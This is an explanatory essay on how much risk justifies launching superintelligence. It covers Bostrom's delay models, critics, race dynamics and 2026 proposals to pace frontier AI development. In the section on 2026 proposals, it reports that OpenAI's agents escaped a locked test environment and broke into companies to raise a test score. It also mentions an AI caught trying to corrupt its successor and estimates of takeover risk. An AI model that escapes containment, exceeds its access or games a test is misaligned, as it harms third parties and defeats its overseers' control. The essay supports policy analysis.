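If the choice is now or never, a good enough future justifies almost any risk. If people can wait, even an infinitely good future justifies launching now only when the risk is below 34 percent. The limit is

(m0 + discount rate)/(m0 + discount rate + r).

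The better the future would be, the more people lose from each year of delay, but also from a failed launch. Once the future is much better than the present, these two losses grow together, and the best launch date depends on how fast the risk falls compared with how fast deaths and discounting reduce the benefit. As with a pause that might become permanent, a larger benefit raises the highest risk at which launching now is justified, but only up to a limit.

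The effect of discounting depends on how good life would be after the launch. A 3 percent discount rate lowers the threshold for launching now from 19 to 15 percent if life would be no better than today, but raises it from 19 to 32 percent if life would be ten times as good.

People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses a risk aversion coefficient of 0.26 for years of life, based on health surveys. At that level, a person would need about a 60 percent chance of doubling their remaining life to accept the bet. When life after the launch is twice as good and the risk starts at 50 percent, including this risk aversion lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

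A strict ceiling on the value of a long life would matter more. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, in which years beyond about 70 add little. On this view, a young adult who expects to reach 70 anyway would gain hardly anything from living longer, and should accept a large risk only for a much better life. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people undervalue later years because they associate them with illness. In one study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

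### Pausing once the system exists

So far, safety research has progressed at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once researchers had the finished system, because they could study it directly and use it to help with the work. Progress would then slow as the easiest problems ran out. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five more years, and 2 percent a year after that.

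At these rates, the first 3.6 months remove 30 percent of the risk, and the following year removes a quarter of what remains. At 5 percent a year, the next five years remove only 23 percent of what is left after that, so a short pause is often best. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 percent, about 9 months for 20 percent, and 1.3 years for 50 percent.

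Bostrom also lets the decision maker speed up development. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best plan is to skip the five years of development entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." By his figures, people would accept a 26 percent risk at launch instead of 20 percent to get the benefits five years sooner.

That advice assumes that rushing does not make the system more dangerous or the later research less productive, and that developers actually stop at the end. Bostrom says a leading company could use up its lead over rivals on extra precautions, and he likes that such a pause would end automatically once a rival caught up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months. He also worries that a government ban could become permanent or push development to less careful countries. He says his models do not on their own support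 any particular policy, including the current proposals to slow AI.

The best length for a pause also depends on test results. In another model, the initial risk is one of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and the decision maker doesn't know which. Researchers test the system each time they cut the risk by another 20 percent, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Someone who thinks risks of 5 and 95 percent are equally likely would, after a single pass, put the chance that the risk is 95 percent at only 5 percent. But if the possible risks were 10 and 20 percent, a pass would lower the chance that the risk is 20 percent only from 50 to 47 percent.

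With testing, the launch date depends on the results instead of being fixed in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent, because good results let people launch sooner. Expected utility rises in every scenario, but by less than 4 percent, because the tests are infrequent and crude. The tests have no value if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

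### Objections from the living

Bostrom counts only the welfare of people who are already alive. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most of these people want other things too, including a future for humanity after their own deaths. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He also criticizes Bostrom for ignoring consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence.

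Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argues in a comment on the forum version of Bostrom's paper that people want their children to have happy lives, the world to continue, and a society they can understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favors waiting, while concern for parents favors hurrying. He adds that superintelligence might help people understand the world, which is already mysterious to most of them. He agrees that a wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis.

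Another commenter points out that, by the now-or-never formula, people in any earlier century should have taken a 90 percent risk of extinction for a 10 percent chance of living another 1,400 years. If they had, probably none of us would exist.

Bostrom replies that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it is useful to work out each part's implications separately. He adds that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. A survey by Schubert and colleagues, mentioned in the forum discussion, provides some evidence for this. When asked in the most direct way, participants did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

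That reply justifies writing the paper, but the surgery comparison is still a poor guide to policy. A failed operation normally kills only the patient, while a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone. People who care even moderately about humanity's survival should therefore set a lower risk threshold than Bostrom's, and those who don't want superintelligence at all would be undergoing the operation without their consent.

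Other critics say Bostrom gives too little attention to the possibility of extending lives without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine could slow aging, people would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom includes a case in which the death rate falls to its post-launch level as soon as the system is ready. With an initial risk of 50 percent and a system that is ready immediately, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5 percent. But he doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in slowing aging would be a good reason to delay, but said it had been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late instead of early.

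A failed launch might also be worse than death, for instance if a few people used superintelligence to enslave everyone else. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97 to 49 percent.

### Counting future people

Bostrom had taken the opposite perspective in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste," which counts everyone who might ever live. From that perspective, he argued, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. For example, if humanity could flourish for a billion years after a successful launch, a 1,000-year delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk of extinction by more than about one in a million.

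If the launch were delayed by a year, 62 million people, about 0.75 percent of those alive, would die before it. If only people alive today count, the delay has to cut the risk of extinction by up to about 0.75 percentage points to be justified. In a 2013 paper that Haggstrom quotes, Bostrom also counted future lives and estimated that a cut of one-millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, an even smaller cut would justify the delay, so the required improvement in safety is more than a million times smaller than when only people alive today count.

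This assumes that nothing else could destroy humanity during the wait. A model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites, drops that assumption. Humanity faces some other risk of extinction each year, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and a successful launch ends it. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing, in percentage terms, exactly as fast as the yearly background risk. If h is that background risk and safety research lowers the launch risk at rate r, people should launch when

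p < h/(h + r).

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, with the yearly chance that humanity dies out in place of the chance that one person dies. With the launch risk falling by 10 percent a year and no discounting, the two ways of counting compare as follows. The background risks are made up for illustration:

| Who counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Launch now if risk is below | Best delay if risk starts at 50% |
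|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 2.5% (one person's death) | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Everyone, including future people | 1% (extinction) | 9% | 17 years |
| Everyone, including future people | 0.1% (extinction) | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Everyone, including future people | 0.01% (extinction) | 0.09% | 59 years |

If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, counting future people makes the threshold for launching now about 20 times stricter. In Bostrom's model, about 60 percent of the people alive today would die during the 38-year wait.

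But counting future people does not necessarily favor a permanent halt. If the background risk never fell, humanity would eventually die out without superintelligence, so launching at some point would be better than never launching unless the launch were certain to cause extinction. On this assumption, people who care about the distant future should wait much longer than Bostrom suggests, but their now-or-never threshold is higher than his 97 percent. A permanent halt makes sense only if humanity has another way to become safe. If humanity had a 90 percent chance of an equally good future without superintelligence, the threshold would be at most 10 percent.

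Binder's rule also suggests that safety research could backfire. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the risk from launching fell below 9 percent, even if the best threshold for humanity was 0.9 percent. A discovery that cut the risk from 12 to 5 percent could therefore lead the government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

### Risk from time and risk from progress

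In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, study this background risk for technology in general. Like *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the paper distinguishes *state risk*, which comes from staying at a dangerous level of technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from each new step. Faster progress reduces state risk because people spend less time at each level. It leaves transition risk unchanged if the danger of each step doesn't depend on how quickly it is taken.

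Suppose that humanity has to get through a dangerous period with a state risk of 0.5 percent a year, and needs 20 new technologies to reach safety, each with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction:

| Pace | Years in danger | Risk from each step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 1% | 36% |
| Twice as fast | 25 | 1% | 28% |
| Twice as fast, with riskier steps | 25 | 2% | 41% |

Doubling the pace is safer unless it makes each step much more dangerous. Stopping halfway would be worst in the long run, because the state risk would continue indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of the standoffs would probably end in catastrophe.

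Faster growth can also reduce risk by making people richer and so, as in Jones's model, more willing to give up consumption for safety. If governments respond sensibly, the yearly risk may rise as dangerous technologies arrive, then fall as societies spend more on protection. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high." Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, so there is no extra risk for the expected benefits to justify.

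This is a good argument against halting all technology, but a much weaker one for hurrying AI in particular, because the result for state risk requires everything that affects safety to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safeguards keep improving on their original schedule. Humanity has a chance of surviving at the slower pace, but extinction is certain at the faster one.

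## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

In 2026 many AI developers began to fear a situation like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, in which dangerous technology speeds up but safeguards do not. AI systems were doing a growing share of building their successors. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training its models. He added that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

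### The letter and the essays

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about *frontier* AI, meaning the most capable systems. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

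The signatories mentioned the benefits as something to protect. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time if it is to realize AI's potential, and that no company or country can currently slow the others. This is an argument from option value, so it doesn't depend on a stopping threshold. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary can still want the ability to order one. That may be why OpenAI could back the letter. OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

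Amodei went further in September, when he called for companies to slow down now. He gave the benefits as a reason not to stop. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He wanted to slow down because researchers could now learn a great deal from the extra time. When others proposed a pause in 2023, AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. With current models, he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom prefers a short pause late in development for a similar reason.

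His plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

In a second essay, published on November 30, Amodei called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. His reasons included the benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

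The next day, Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the longer waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and that Anthropic's version would delay it by about four weeks. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain, though he also proposed other measures and would let a government agency lengthen the wait.

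Several critics want more. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to reach a deal with China, and resume only if the talks failed. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that careful companies can make AI safe. The complaint is fair, because Amodei's case against a pause relies on this claim as well as on the benefits.

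Other critics object to the method or to the people in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but doesn't want AI companies to police themselves, especially the one in the lead. That objection doesn't depend on the size of the benefits. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting AI and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He finds pacing more promising, but says nobody knows what it means in practice. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research but are less convinced by other parts of the letter's case.

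A few supporters argue that the benefits are themselves a reason to slow down. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) has the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." If careful development avoids accidents that would set the whole field back, people may get the benefits sooner by going more slowly. In that case there is no trade-off between benefits and safety, at least for the first part of a slowdown.

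### Four ways to slow down

The most detailed plans come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared shortly after the letter. The group suggests four options for the US government:

1. Pause all improvement of frontier models for a time. Companies would spend their entire computing power, or *compute*, on serving customers.
2. Set minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable.
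3. Let companies use only older models for AI research, for instance those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Cap the existential risk that each company may create, as judged by outside assessors.

Under the first two options, people would keep the AI they already have and lose only further improvements, whereas halting a drug immediately ends its benefit to patients. Companies would also keep earning money, which would make the rules easier to accept.

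Under the second option, companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share, because regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. This would discourage cheating, since a company that used the share to improve its models would pay for all the work and give the results to its rivals.

The fourth option is the only one with an explicit stopping threshold. The AI Futures Project considers it the best in principle, because it rewards companies for being safe instead of merely slow. A company with strong evidence of safety could move faster, and one that caught a model trying to corrupt its successor would have to withdraw the model. But the group warns that assessors could be incompetent or come under pressure from companies and politicians.

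By late November the group's blog had carried a post against a similar option, in which a company must convince auditors that each model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model powerful enough to be dangerous, and that auditors under pressure would probably approve such models anyway. Westover compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than she expects.

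### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, capping existential risk at 1 percent per company per month. It assumes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time would be 75 percent. The group thinks the United States could reduce that chance to about 40 percent with good risk assessments and a slower pace, and still stay ahead of China.

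If three frontier companies each run a 1 percent monthly risk of a takeover, the chance of getting through n months without one is 0.99^(3n). After 17 months that chance is about 60 percent, which gives the 40 percent risk in the example. At full speed, a total risk of 75 percent over 18 months equals about 2.5 percent per company per month, so the cap would cut the average monthly risk by more than half.

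But the calculation leaves out the effect of slowing down. If the 18 months stretched to 30, a risk of 1 percent per company per month would add up to 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a monthly cap of just under 0.6 percent per company. The group calls its figure rough and expects the monthly risk to be lower at first and higher later.

Its authors admit that even 1 percent is "enormously high." They compare it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a 1-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, about 14,000 times the aviation limit. A plane crash also kills at most a few hundred people. If an AI takeover killed everyone, a 1 percent risk would mean about 80 million expected deaths per company each month.

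The AI Futures Project never weighs the benefits of AI against the risk that its proposed cap would allow. It suggests setting the cap at the lowest risk the United States could achieve on its own if other countries did not regulate AI adequately, and relaxing it if China sped up.

Under the one-off rule, a rival can raise the threshold this much. Suppose that if American companies stopped for good, a Chinese company would build the same AI with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and success would be equally good whoever achieved it. Stopping is then worth a quarter of a success, so the threshold is 75 percent, whatever the size of the benefits. Now suppose that stopping would also bring a 50 percent chance of an international agreement that leads to a safe launch later. Leaving aside the loss from delay, stopping is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5 percent of a success. The threshold falls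 to 37.5 percent, slightly below the risk in the group's example.

If the group's figures are right, counting the lives that AI might save does not weaken the case for slowing down either. The group expects a delay of roughly a year to lower the risk by 35 percentage points, more than 45 times the 0.75-point reduction needed to make up for the deaths during that year. Someone who accepts Bostrom's way of counting could still object that the slowdown would lower the risk by much less.

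Existing rules also contain little about benefits. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to define risk levels in advance, mainly by what a model can do. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code sets no maximum probability of harm and does not require companies to compare risks with benefits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also uses capability levels, and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. Such limits leave out benefits, as do the American safety goals for nuclear plants, but only the nuclear goals include numbers that an outsider could check.

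### When a risk cap and a deadline can both hold

Capping the risk from AI may require a long delay, but a regulator who wants to stay ahead of China can accept only a short one. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. In his example, which uses the AI Futures Project's figures, the regulator caps the combined hazard of three companies at 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent each. She also promises that no advance in AI will arrive more than 12 months late, because China would need about a year to catch up.

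Whether she can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is:

1. By the end of the 18 months, a model without any new safety measures would have a hazard 57 times the cap. Researchers therefore have to halve the hazard nearly six times.
2. If companies spent all their compute on safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, assuming the productivity that Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's figures. The whole task would take 17.2 months.
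3. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay.
4. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as assumed, there isn't enough time. No rule can then keep both promises.

This minimum is too generous, because it leaves no compute for building the AI itself. Gan therefore describes a plan in which companies could spend the first year only on safety research, then follow their original development schedule a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the example, so after the delay they need only an eighth of their compute for the schedule instead of half, and they spend the rest on safety.

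The plan fulfills both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, but over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services, because the later services are much more valuable. If the regulator knows that research is fully as productive as assumed, a milder plan also leaves a risk of 8 percent, and customers lose 4.1 percent of that value.

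Gan does not combine the lost services with the risk, but a rough calculation is possible. Under the plan, customers have a 92 percent chance of receiving 87 percent of the services, or 80 percent of the full amount on average. At full speed they can expect about 30 percent at most, since a catastrophe would probably end the services within 18 months. The plan would still be better if AI services were worth twice as much.

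The starting risk matters much more. If the full-speed risk is below about 15 percent, as in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the plan loses more services than it saves over the five years. This comparison counts only services, but a catastrophe would also destroy everything people would have had afterward. Including those losses would justify the plan at a lower starting risk.

A monthly cap also gives less protection than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at Gan's cap for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. His plan carries much less risk because the hazard is far below the cap for most of that time. A limit on total risk over the whole period would address this problem directly.

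Slowing down can do harm if safety research achieves nothing, because dangerous models are in use for longer. In that case, the minimum shares of compute raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points and the rule about older models by 16.8. The plan to do safety research first depends on lessons from today's models still applying to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became obsolete, the plan would work only if research were more productive than Gan assumes.

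All of these percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's guesses. Even if those guesses are wrong, a government that promises both a strict limit on risk and a short delay is assuming that safety research works well, and it should try to find out whether that is true.

### Why rivals accept more risk

A developer that races for a large prize may accept risks that all the developers together would reject. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this with two competitors, which could be companies or countries. Whoever launches first pays a cost I. If the AI is safe, the winner gains V and the loser gets nothing. If it isn't, with probability p, both lose D.

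A competitor who expects the other to launch compares two results:

- launching first is worth (1 − p) × V − p × D − I;
- letting the other launch is worth −p × D.

The catastrophe appears in both, so it cancels out, and the competitor launches as soon as V exceeds I/(1 − p), however bad the catastrophe would be. A developer with no rival would wait until V exceeded (I + pD)/(1 − p), and a planner who counted both competitors' losses would wait until it exceeded (I + 2pD)/(1 − p). Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which a competitor launches even though the launch has negative value to it.

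Rearranging the formulas gives the highest acceptable risk in each case. Here the cost I is 1:

| | In a race | With no rival | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize 20, catastrophe costs each side 100 | 95% | 16% | 9% |
| Prize 40, catastrophe costs each side 100 | 97.5% | 28% | 16% |
| Prize 20, catastrophe costs each side 200 | 95% | 9% | 5% |

A larger prize raises all three thresholds. A worse catastrophe lowers the planner's threshold but has no effect on the race.

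Competitors who think they are safer than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. Suppose one believes its own AI has a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival's has 20 percent. With a catastrophe valued at −100 and no prize, launching is worth −10 − 1, or −11, while letting the rival launch is worth −20. A worse catastrophe then makes launching first more attractive. Tan says that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have all justified their work with arguments of this kind. Amodei rejects part of that description. He says he wants to lead other companies toward safer practices by example, and that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

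Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, but the model gives more reason for hope. If the prize is 20, the loss is 100 and the risk is 50 percent, launching is worth −41 and letting the rival launch is worth −50, so it is better to launch if the rival is about to. If neither launches, both get 0, so each would gladly wait if it could be sure that the other was waiting too. The tools that the letter's signatories asked for would help most in this situation, because they would let each side check on the other.

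Checking works less well near the end of a race. Tan points out that a country may rush out an unsafe system if it sees that its rival is about to launch. Sharing the prize would reduce that temptation. With a loss of 100 and a risk of 10 percent, promising the loser about 48 percent of the gains would align the racing threshold with the planner's, whatever the size of the prize. But that promise, like the tax on AI owners in Chen's paper, might no longer be enforceable once the winner had become so powerful.

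Another remedy is to make whoever launches an unsafe system pay 2D. Tan acknowledges that nobody has that much money when the threat is to humanity, but smaller penalties would still discourage some launches. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want to keep companies liable for the harm they do, but say that liability alone isn't enough.

Company rules can also allow competition to weaken safeguards. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing them will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but if every company had such a clause, a release by the least careful company could lead all the others to relax their safeguards.

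### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

The case for a high threshold is weaker if the United States can slow down without losing to China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that it can. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines only national security.

The United States leads China in AI research by only a few months, but it has about nine times as much AI compute. As AI takes over more of the research, compute increasingly determines the speed of research. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of AI. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety, then keep pace with China using only part of its compute.

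Even if Chinese and American models became equally good, the United States could run many more copies. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China put half a unit into research and the United States matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses, such as running AI workers in the economy or defending against attacks. That is 17 times the 0.5 units China would have left.

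Parrack also thinks pacing might not slow development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A lead is also worth little if China can steal it. The AI Futures Project makes the same point, and estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from their models.

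The compute advantage is the best part of this argument, but it depends on several conditions. American companies divide their compute among themselves, while China might pool its own, and export controls on advanced chips might fail. Parrack considers both possibilities. A large stock of chips would also be less useful if a small lead in AI quickly became decisive.

If Parrack is right, regulators have more time than Gan assumes. Allowing a delay of two years instead of one lowers Gan's minimum for the productivity of safety research from 57 to 41 percent of the assumed level. Lifland's goal of making the risk very small would take more than two years, so it would need China's cooperation.

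China initially called the idea a "Cold War tactic," according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI talks with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid progress and prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them.
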